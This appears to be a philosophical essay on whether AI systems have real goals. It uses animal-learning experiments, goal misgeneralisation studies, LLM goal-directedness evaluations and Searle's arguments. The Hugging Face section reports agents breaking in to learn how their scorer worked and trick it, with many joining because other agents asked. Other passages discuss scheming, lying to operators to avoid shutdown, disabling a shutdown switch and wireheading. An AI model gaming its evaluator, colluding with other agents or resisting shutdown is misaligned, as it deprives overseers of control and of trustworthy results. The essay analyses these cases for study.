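Experimenters can also keep the food the same and change what the animal must do to get it. On an omission schedule, the animal gets food only when it withholds a response it has learned. An animal that responds in order to get food should learn to withhold the response, and should keep withholding it because doing so brings food.

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that nobody should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that it depends on both a belief about the action's result and a desire for that result. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defended this with the record of a pigeon on an omission schedule. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and it pecked at the signal. When each peck began to cancel the food,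 the bird kept pecking for a while. Because food no longer followed the signal, the pecking died away. Once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal might keep believing its response brings food as long as food arrives often enough. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't fit the cycle, because the pigeon started pecking again just after it had been getting food by not pecking, when a rational bird would have been most confident that it should hold back.

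A negative result is harder to interpret. Dickinson and a colleague found that making rats thirsty instead of hungry changed their behaviour only if they had earlier had a chance to consume sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who hadn't given them that chance might see no change and wrongly conclude that they weren't acting to get the sugar water. Someone who tests an AI agent by changing what an outcome is worth likewise has to check that the agent has registered the change.

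Heyes and Dickinson also explain that the tests have to use unusual situations because evolution has fitted animals' behaviour to their normal surroundings, where even a fixed reaction will look sensible. Training does much the same for AI systems, so in situations like those it was trained on, a system that has done well in training will look as if it is pursuing the intended goal, whatever is controlling its behaviour.

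### How far the tests assume beliefs and desires

Heyes and Dickinson designed their tests to find out whether an animal has beliefs and desires, without assuming that it does. They did assume that beliefs and desires combine rationally to produce an action. They also wanted to be able to tell when a mental explanation is wrong, since people are tempted to give one even for a sunflower that turns towards the light.

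An experimenter can describe the results without this theory. If a rat presses less after devaluation, the food's current value affects its pressing, whatever the mechanism. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, hold that theories built entirely from learned associations can account for the decisions that people usually explain by belief and desire. In one such theory, the thought of an outcome calls to mind the action that has produced it before, while in another the thought of a possible action calls to mind its outcome.

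Philosophers commonly distinguish responses, which are explained by associations, from purposive actions, which must be explained by reasons. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, because no single model of explanation fits them all. So an animal that passes both tests acts for the sake of an outcome in some sense, but the tests don't show which sense.

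This makes the evidential reading of the dependence claim hard to apply. One of the main ways to show that an animal has beliefs and desires is to test whether its behaviour depends on the value of an outcome and on what brings that outcome about. An observer who had to establish cognition before attributing goals would have to do so without the most useful experiments.

We can apply both tests to machines. Suppose a chess tournament changes its rules so that a draw scores as much as a win. Once given the new scores, a program that searches ahead will accept draws it used to avoid. A program that looks up its replies in a stored table will play as before until somebody rewrites the table. The thermostat with a broken boiler fails the second test because it keeps closing its switch.

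### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations that an AI system can learn a goal that fits its training perfectly but is still the wrong one. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which training makes behaviour more likely if it earns numerical rewards. In the best-known experiment, the system played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

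At least three goals fit what the trained agent did: getting the coin, going right and reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places to separate getting the coin from the other two. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new situation the system keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. They then made the end wall permeable to separate going right from reaching the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

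The system was an actor-critic pair, and Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions of reward for 950 images of the game. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no measurable difference. When the wall was permeable, the predictions were highest just before the agent passed through it. So the actor's behaviour is best described as going right, while the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

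Going right predicted the agent's behaviour far better than getting the coin did, but the agent was apparently not completely indifferent to coins. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often the agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The real agent missed it less often.

Training on more varied levels largely removed the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level found coins anywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports correct generalisation from an agent whose training levels all had the coin on the right, although the agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without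 any signal of when it had earned a reward.

Langosco and colleagues ran similar experiments in mazes. One agent learned to go to a yellow line. When the researchers replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training had fitted both a goal about colour and a goal about shape, so they had to separate the two to find out which it had learned.

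In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest brought a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. MEG can't be used to distinguish a means from an end, but the experimenters could do so here because the agent kept pursuing keys it no longer needed.

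Misdirected behaviour may come from pursuing the wrong goal or simply from incompetence. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' descriptions of agents and devices to policies in a simple grid. A policy that reliably went to where the target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started from elsewhere. Both would have earned a low reward, but only the first could have skilfully reached a place nobody wanted it to go.

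### Unable, or not trying

Many measures, including one by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, count how well a system achieves a goal, so a weak system can look unmotivated. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues correct for ability with this formula:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the system's abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and choosing them as well as the model's measuring skill allows would give 18 cm. The model's towers average 17 cm, so its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

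Finding the 18 is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, which a model could measure any number of times, with a random error each time. They first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its error. Then they ran 10,000 simulations in which a builder made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average result was what the model could have achieved if it had measured as carefully in the larger task as it did when measuring was its only task.

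In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third task, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The fourth task combined measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all since superseded. They ran each model 30 times on each version of a task.

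Most of the models fell short of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built towers that weren't the best available. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but in the larger task it did no better than models that were worse at building, so it got a lower score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

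The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with a few exceptions, in a similar order for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and they say that establishing this would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement made them worse, but even with encouragement it did much less well than it could have.

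A low score shows that a model isn't using all its abilities for the goal in the prompt, but not what it is doing instead. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its output short and finish quickly, and a model that pursues those goals as well will take few measurements. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the way people and animals balance their explicit goals against saving energy. An experimenter could distinguish indifference to the tower from a preference for brevity by letting the model take several measurements with no more text than it needs for one. A model that was saving words should then measure more.

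The method also assumes that the models try harder at the small tasks than at the large one. If a model puts equally little effort into both, the method will underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score.

### An agent in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's behaviour and examined its internal workings. They used GPT-OSS-20B, which researchers can inspect because OpenAI has published its weights. The model received a grid as text, showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and had to reach the goal one step at a time. It attempted each of 300 grids, which varied in size and difficulty, ten times.

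An agent that reaches the goal square may, like the CoinRun agent, just tend to move in a certain direction. To test this, the experimenters reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes keep the task equally hard, but an agent that just moved right would do much worse. None of them made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance.

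The experimenters then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key 17% of the time, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of its attempts, whereas an agent with no preference would have done so about half the time. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key.

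Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't always override this. "It wants to reach the goal square" predicts most of what the agent did, but relying on it alone would lead to wrong predictions about grids with keys.

### What a probe can and cannot show

When the agent makes a bad move, it may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be mistaken about where things are. Its moves look the same in both cases. To find out more, Arghal and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers inside it. Researchers train the probe on many cases where they know the fact, then test it on new ones. If it does much better than guessing, the activations contain information about the fact.

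The probes classified each square of the grid as the agent, the goal, a wall or empty. The best kind of probe was right about 70% of the time. Even in the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two steps from their true positions, but it was poor at identifying walls. The experimenters used its output to draw the map that the model seemed to have, worked out the best moves on that map, and compared them with what the agent did.

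About 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible but not certain. Some matches must be luck, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. Over all moves, the real grid also predicted the agent's behaviour slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 83%). The researchers attribute this to the probe, which had to name a single square for the agent and another for the goal even when the model's information was blurred. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the maps fitted more of the moves than the real grid did, but extra candidates also make a match more likely.

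Other probes were trained to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. The best one got the first move right 42% of the time using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the activations contained some information about later moves, but usually not enough to recover a complete plan.

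Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe has found, which can be present in the activations as a by-product of something else. A powerful probe may also do some of the computation itself, for instance by finding a route through the grid when the model has not. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by trying probes of different sizes. The largest was not consistently the best, which suggests that the probes weren't simply solving the mazes.

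To show that a model uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes, as Heyes and Dickinson did with animals. One method is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two versions of a task, such as the same grid with the goal in different places, and copy activations from the first run into the second. If the copied activations carry the goal's location and the model relies on them, the agent in the second run should head for the goal's location in the first.

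When Arghal and colleagues did this at a single layer, in the places where their probes had read the map, the agent's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, and only at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the model produced its move. Replacing everything the model has computed from the grid's description is not very different from showing it another grid, so this hardly shows that the decoded map guides the agent. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether it does, and note that other researchers have also found it easier to read information from a single layer than to change behaviour there.

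Such experiments can succeed. Arghal and colleagues report that an earlier team trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that an internal representation of the board affected its predictions. Whether such a state is a genuine representation is a question for philosophers of mind, but to predict what an agent will do, it is enough to know that it will go somewhere else if the state changes.

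### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to work out a goal from a single episode that nobody designed to reveal it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early report that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. The three had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

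Each agent in the test had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string that would prove its success. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the scorer worked, and less by stealing answers. Three kinds of evidence support this:

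- Within hours of first communicating, and more than two days before the attack, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task.
- They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. This was false, but it would explain why they didn't simply hand in their flags.
- Many were confident that their own task was impossible. By the test designers' estimate, this was true of 30 to 40% of the tasks, and nobody can steal a legitimate solution that doesn't exist.

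The first of these is rather like a devaluation test, because the agents kept going after they had the flags, when stealing them was no longer worth anything. The written reasoning suggests the same thing. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to specific tasks or obtaining shared credentials.

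Another explanation is that many agents joined because others asked them to. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the rest for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help other agents, and one researcher pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation's scope did not include whether this explains their behaviour.

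The evidence has other weaknesses. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The agents' activity around Hugging Face fell after the break-in turned up nothing useful about the scorer, as one would expect if they were after the scorer. But a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, for reasons METR could not establish, and this alone would have reduced the activity.

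Testers could separate the explanations better by telling a new group of agents, truthfully and convincingly, that nobody checks how they obtained a flag. Agents that wanted information about the scorer would then have little reason to seek it, and should hand in their flags and stop. Those that join because others ask them to should still join. METR could not have run this experiment on the main model involved, whose motive was in dispute, because it had no access to that model.

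The answer affects how developers should prevent the problem. If the agents were after solutions, developers should keep solutions out of their reach. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, that would have done little, but removing the impossible tasks might have prevented much of the trouble.

### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming, by which they mean the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In their view, the main faults of the ape research were that it attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They warn against repeating these mistakes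 in research on scheming.

In a famous anecdote from that period, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some signs, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Her trainers could say that she had invented a name for the swan. A sceptic could say that she had seen some water and a bird, and had made a sign for each. The anecdote fits both explanations, and collecting more like it would not have helped to decide between them. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, went back to the video recordings and found that Nim was often repeating signs that his teacher had just made. The written records of Nim's signs could not have revealed this rival explanation.

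A transcript in which an AI agent lies to its operators can be ambiguous in the same way. The agent may be deceiving them to protect a goal of its own, but it may also be continuing a story that the prompt suggested, following an instruction too literally, or making a mistake. Writing that "it schemed to avoid shutdown" doesn't make the first explanation any more likely.

To answer the complaint about anecdotes, a researcher who reports one striking transcript should also report how many attempts it took to produce and how often the same thing happened when the agent had nothing to gain. METR's report includes many counts, such as roughly 700 of 1,200 agents taking part in the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had been in contact with the others, so these counts can't show how likely an agent was to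 get involved. Researchers could compare agents given possible tasks with agents given impossible ones. If both kinds were equally likely to start looking for ways to cheat, the impossible tasks would explain less than METR supposes.

Mental vocabulary does less harm when researchers say beforehand what results would count against it. Heyes and Dickinson wrote about beliefs and desires throughout, but they specified results that would show an animal had neither. Summerfield and colleagues have a strong case against studies that never specify such results. Their criticism doesn't show that AI systems don't scheme, since an uncontrolled study is weak evidence either way.

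To test for scheming, an experimenter could vary whether breaking a rule would help the agent with its task and whether the agent has reason to think that somebody is watching. Suppose there are 100 trials in each of the four combinations. If the agent is hiding its pursuit of the task, it should break the rule mostly when this helps and nobody seems to be watching, perhaps 40 times in that combination and 5 times in each of the others. A careless agent should break it about equally often in all four. If the agent is only acting out a story about a rebellious machine, the result should change when the experimenter rewrites the prompt so that it no longer resembles such a story but keeps the incentives the same.

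## The objection that without consciousness or representation there are no real goals

Suppose the agent in that experiment had broken the rule mostly when this helped it and nobody seemed to be watching. The philosopher John Searle would still have denied that the agent wanted anything. In his view, a computer has no beliefs, desires or motives, however it behaves, because it is not conscious. Other philosophers think cognition is possible without consciousness, but only in a system with internal states that have meaning without anyone assigning it, and critics of AI often say that computers have no such states. Either view would support step 3 of the critics' argument, that AI systems are not cognitive.

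### Searle's argument against Bostrom

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality, the property of being about something. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with instructions in English. People pass him messages in Chinese, and by following the instructions he writes sensible replies without understanding a word. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. He thought that intentionality in people and animals comes from causal features of the brain.

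In 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books, under the title *What Your Computer Can't Know*. In steps, his argument runs:

1. Mountains exist whatever anyone thinks, so they are observer-independent. Money exists only because people treat certain things as money, so it is observer-relative.
2. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding is observer-independent. A pocket calculator only goes through a series of electronic states. Those states are observer-independent too, but they amount to adding only because a conscious being can interpret them that way.
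3. The same is true of everything a computer computes. People may describe a computer as believing or wanting something, but nothing psychological in the machine corresponds to the description.
4. A motive is real only in a conscious being, and computers are not conscious.
5. So a computer has no real motives, and in particular no malicious ones.
6. So there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will set out on their own to destroy us.

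Searle's passage about the calculator rests on an argument, although a blog post that quotes it, *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), calls it something like a semantic quibble. In Preston's reconstruction, a computation consists of operations on symbols, and nothing in physics makes a state a symbol, so somebody has to treat it as one. But whether a state is about something doesn't depend on how anybody treats it, so computation alone can't make a state be about anything. Searle concedes less here than in the Chinese room argument, where he allowed that the computer at least manipulates symbols.

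Luciano Floridi, whose own book Searle criticised in the same review, replied in a letter that many things are neither simply objective nor simply relative. Whether something is food depends on the organism as well as the substance, yet sand is never food. A calculator's states may be similar, since somebody has to read them as sums but nobody could get a useful weather forecast out of them. Floridi still wrote in the same letter that computers can't think or know.

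Searle also distinguished three things people may mean when they say that something "wants" or "means" something. A thirsty person has intrinsic intentionality, since her desire is about water whatever anyone else thinks. A sentence in a book has derived intentionality, which comes from the people who use the language. Someone who says that water is trying to get to the bottom of a slope attributes only "as-if" intentionality to it, since the water has no desires. A university handout, *Searle*, says that a chess computer that "wants" to take a bishop has at most an intentionality derived from its programmers.

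Searle's argument allowed for minds that are not made of neurons. He thought an artificial brain would have to reproduce whatever gives real brains the power to cause consciousness, just as an artificial heart has to pump blood, which it can do without muscle tissue but a computer model of a heart cannot do. He also thought that nobody yet knew which materials could cause consciousness.

### His answer about behaviour

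Searle anticipated the reply that appropriate behaviour is enough, and he agreed that for many purposes it is. If a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, he asked, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" But he thought that fear of a maliciously motivated superintelligence makes sense only if the motive is real.

He also said it was easy to imagine a conscious programmer building robots that kill every human they recognise. So he accepted that machines without motives could find people and kill them. His reassurance covers only machines that set out to kill people on their own. The Quanta essay makes a similar exception for systems that people instruct to do harm.

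Levine, a sympathetic reader of Searle, says in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that computers are no more likely to rise up against us than tables and chairs, because they don't want anything. He adds that a computer will not object if people rewrite its instructions to stay in charge of it. This is true if an objection is a feeling. But a table does nothing to prevent people from moving it, while the system in the shutdown example disables its switch because that makes its task more likely to succeed, even though it feels nothing either.

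### Dangers without malice

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replies that Searle is mistaken, because the danger of AI lies in what it does. Self-driving cars were already dangerous enough that Google had gone to great efforts to make its own safe. Some of the dangers Hibbard lists come from "wireheading", in which a system interferes with the source of its reward, something it could do without disliking anyone. A cleaning robot that earns approval when its camera shows a clean floor could cover the camera. An assistant that earns approval from its user could find ways to make the user easier to please.

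In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published a fuller reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It argues that Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were criticising a scenario that Bostrom doesn't describe, in which computers become more like people until they feel pride or resentment and rebel. Bostrom's machine gets better at prediction and planning, and it acts on whichever plans rank highest. He writes in the book that his definition of superintelligence takes no position on conscious experience, and in a footnote that he makes no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality", but Searle's review mentions neither passage.

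The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, says the main worry is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He means decisions with high expected utility, according to a utility function that people have presumably specified and that may leave out something they care about. If a system controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. Suppose a program runs a farm's pumps, and its objective depends on the size of the harvest but not on the level of the river. If every extra thousand litres of water adds even one gram of wheat, the best plan by that objective is to pump the river dry, and the program would do so without any hostility towards the fish.

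Searle had claimed in the review that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of doing so. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chess board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. Anyone in that position would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at this. They would not care whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

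MIRI also gives the real case of Knight Capital, a firm whose faulty trading software made millions of automated decisions in forty-five minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million. This is good evidence that a program can do great damage without malice. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's argument, because the software wasn't pursuing an end by means its owners had failed to foresee, and it did nothing to stop them from switching it off.

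In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström comes closer to what Bostrom needs. He accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of argument, but points out Searle's admission that a computer could in principle duplicate all of a brain's outward behaviour. Such a computer would have to contain structures that played the role of desires. Häggström calls these "z-desires" (z for "zombie"). They resemble Chalmers's quasi-desires, except that z-desires are the structures that produce the behaviour.

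Häggström's everyday example is a chess program that adjusts how it values positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to value having both rooks on the c-file, and will then tend to move them there, although no programmer told it to. This answers Searle's point about robots that a conscious mind has programmed to kill, because the programmers supplied the goal of winning, but the z-desire about the rooks came from the program's own practice. With the CoinRun agent, even the main goal was not the one its designers had intended.

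Häggström then asks why a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way. If the lack of real desires is the only obstacle, it could. But a chess program's preference for the c-file is no evidence that a machine would actually form one.

### How much of Searle's argument survives

If step 4 is true, step 5 follows, and nobody should call a computer malicious except as a figure of speech. But step 4 needs more support than the Chinese room gives it. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the original argument was about understanding and doesn't directly support Searle's later claims about consciousness and intentionality. People who separate understanding, consciousness and intentionality might hold that a program could understand something without being conscious, or that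 a robot could have beliefs and desires roughly like a dog's without understanding any language.

Step 6 does not follow from the earlier steps, even if they are all true. According to step 2, the computer's electronic states are observer-independent. They would move the robotic knight in the same way even if nobody were left to interpret them as chess. The comparison with the heart doesn't help Searle. Although a simulated heart pumps no blood, a computer model of a pilot's decisions does fly the plane once somebody connects it to the controls.

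Someone could still argue that a machine without consciousness could never plan well enough to be a threat, because good planning requires consciousness. MIRI admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. Searle can't use this argument, because he granted that a program could match a brain's behaviour without being conscious. Anyone who does use it is predicting how well machines will plan, which people can test by giving machines planning tasks.

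Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), agrees with Searle that computers have no psychology but isn't reassured. He thinks people already create a greater danger by treating computers as if they believed and desired things, a worry that doesn't depend on any machine having a goal.

### Derived and underived content

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) assume that consciousness is not essential to cognition, but propose that cognition must involve underived content. The content of a sign or internal state is the thing it is about, or what it represents about that thing.

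A blue line on a map stands for a river because mapmakers and readers use blue lines that way. If they all agreed to use blue for roads, the same line would stand for a road, so its content is derived. When a hiker looks up from the map and sees the river, a state of her visual system has the content that there is water ahead. That content is underived, because nobody agreed that the state should mean that and no new agreement would change its meaning.

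In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that brain states don't get their content by agreement. A community can decide that a yellow flag will mean surrender because everyone can pick out a yellow flag. But people can't pick out the neurons that carry someone's wish to go to a restaurant, so they can't assign a meaning to them.

Adams and Aizawa argue against the idea that tools can be part of a mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers had imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook entry among Otto's beliefs. Adams and Aizawa reply that the entry has only derived content, so it is neither a belief nor a memory. The case for excluding computers is similar, since programmers and users decide what a computer's symbols stand for.

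That is a fair description of a program with a variable that someone has named "temperature", but it fits a trained neural network less well. Nobody assigns meanings to the patterns of activations in a language model, as people do with flags. Researchers have to use probes to find out what the patterns stand for, much as they have to investigate what neurons stand for.

A critic may answer that the model learned from text, and that people gave the text its meaning. But Adams and Aizawa reject a similar argument about human minds. People picture two overlapping circles as sets with shared members only because people once agreed to draw sets that way. Adams and Aizawa think this explains how the mental image arose but doesn't show that the image gets its content from the agreement. A defender of language models can say the same about a model's training on text.

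Whether the defender is right depends on what gives a state underived content, which philosophers dispute. Fred Dretske, for example, argues that a state means that something is present if the state's function in the system is to indicate that it is. Some theories of this kind could apply to machines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs of language models have meaning, but they acknowledge that a rival theory based on causal relations implies that some of these outputs do.

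Adams and Aizawa also argue that Dennett can't avoid underived content. If Mike has beliefs only because Ike treats him as having them, we still need to explain where the content of Ike's beliefs comes from. If Ike treats Mike this way because of some real property of Mike's, then Mike has underived content. Dennett would choose the second option, since he held that the pattern in Mike's behaviour exists whether or not anyone observes it. But a chess program's behaviour has such a pattern too, so by the same reasoning the program would seem to have underived content.

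Their other condition is that a cognitive process must be of the right causal kind. Chess grandmasters consider very few moves and chess computers consider millions, and Adams and Aizawa think this difference is too great for the two processes to be of the same kind. In the later article, they wrote that brains can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars because they handle information differently from personal computers and other devices. Computers can now do all three, so these examples no longer support their view, which they presented as empirical and open to refutation by evidence. This doesn't prove that computers do these things as brains do, and Adams and Aizawa never accepted behaviour as proof of cognition.

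### Steering by a map

Inga and Otto both walk to the museum on 53rd Street. If someone changed the address in Otto's notebook, he would walk somewhere else. Adams and Aizawa deny that the notebook entry is a belief, but they don't deny that it guides him, and reading it would help someone predict where he will go.

The same is true of machines. Imagine two delivery robots, one with a street map that its engineers wrote and one that made its own map by driving around. Suppose that on the correct theory of content, whatever it is, the second robot's map has underived content. If the two maps have the same entries and the same connections to the motors, both robots will take the same route to an address. If someone deletes a bridge from both maps, both will take the long way round. What a state does depends on its causal role, meaning its causes and effects, and two states can have the same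 role even if only one has derived content.

Adams and Aizawa's causal condition is more useful for prediction than their requirement of non-derived content. Inga can remember the address in the dark, but Otto can't read it in his notebook, because the two processes work differently. Similarly, an observer who learns how an AI system works may learn where it will fail. Learning that the system's states have only derived content would not help the observer predict whether or where it will fail.

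Even if Adams and Aizawa are right about cognition, their condition rules out goals only if the dependence claim is true on its constitutive reading. They were trying to say what makes a process cognitive, and did not claim that only cognitive processes can be directed at an outcome.

### A recent denial and a recent defence

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have intrinsic intentionality. He compares a person's thought that there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer with a wrong reading is only malfunctioning, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They learn statistical relations between pieces of text without access to what the text is about, and they produce each word by sampling from a probability distribution,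 which involves no commitment to what they produce.

He concludes from this that language models can't be morally responsible for anything. He still says that people should constrain and guide their behaviour, and he does not conclude that they are harmless. If a thermometer connected to a boiler reads too low, the room will overheat, whether we call this a mistake or a malfunction.

His account of training also omits reinforcement learning. He says that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But developers commonly go on to reward a model for outputs it has sampled. Sampling may not be choosing, but reinforcement learning can still direct a model's behaviour towards an outcome.

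Rehak (2025) goes further in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, claiming that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, and that in systems that behave unexpectedly, intention and internal representation "are not present at all". The first claim is about where goals come from, but an assigned goal can still steer a system. The second is partly a factual claim about the system's internals. It is hard to reconcile with the experiment on the game Othello, in which changing a model's internal record of the board changed its moves, unless "representation" means more than a state that carries information and guides behaviour.

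Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite side in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), a defence of AI cognition. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) reports that they consider ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe, desire and wonder. Their main argument is that people make sense of a chatbot by attributing many connected attitudes to it at once. In their view, a system that answers questions knows things, a system that knows things believes them, and a system that acts has intentions.

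These connections hold reasonably well for people, but they may not all hold for a system with a very different history. A chatbot might answer questions well without having any stable desires. Someone who assumes all the connections hold could predict from its answers that it will try to preserve itself, but answering questions is very poor evidence for that. So Cappelen and Dever's conclusion, if true, doesn't support a risk argument by itself, just as Searle's doesn't refute one.

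*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both brains and machines. It defines intentionality as having a finite structure that generates correct answers across a whole domain, and attributes it to current language models. Searle would reply that this definition describes something other than intentionality. But the definition is more useful for prediction, because people can test whether a system correctly answers new questions.

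### Losing track of the world

People who deny that AI systems represent anything could give the better answer that the lack of representation will show in behaviour. A system that has learned which words usually go together, but not how things are, should do well while the word patterns match the facts and fail when they don't. Risk arguments depend on a system staying competent in situations it hasn't met, such as when it is getting around a safeguard. A system without real representations would then be much less dangerous than it looks.

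This answer is about whether a system's states track the world, meaning that they change when the relevant facts change, which is a separate question from whether their content is underived. A map has derived content, but it tracks a coastline well if surveyors correct it every year. A hiker who hallucinates a river in a desert is in a visual state with underived content, but that state tracks nothing and would guide her less well than the map.

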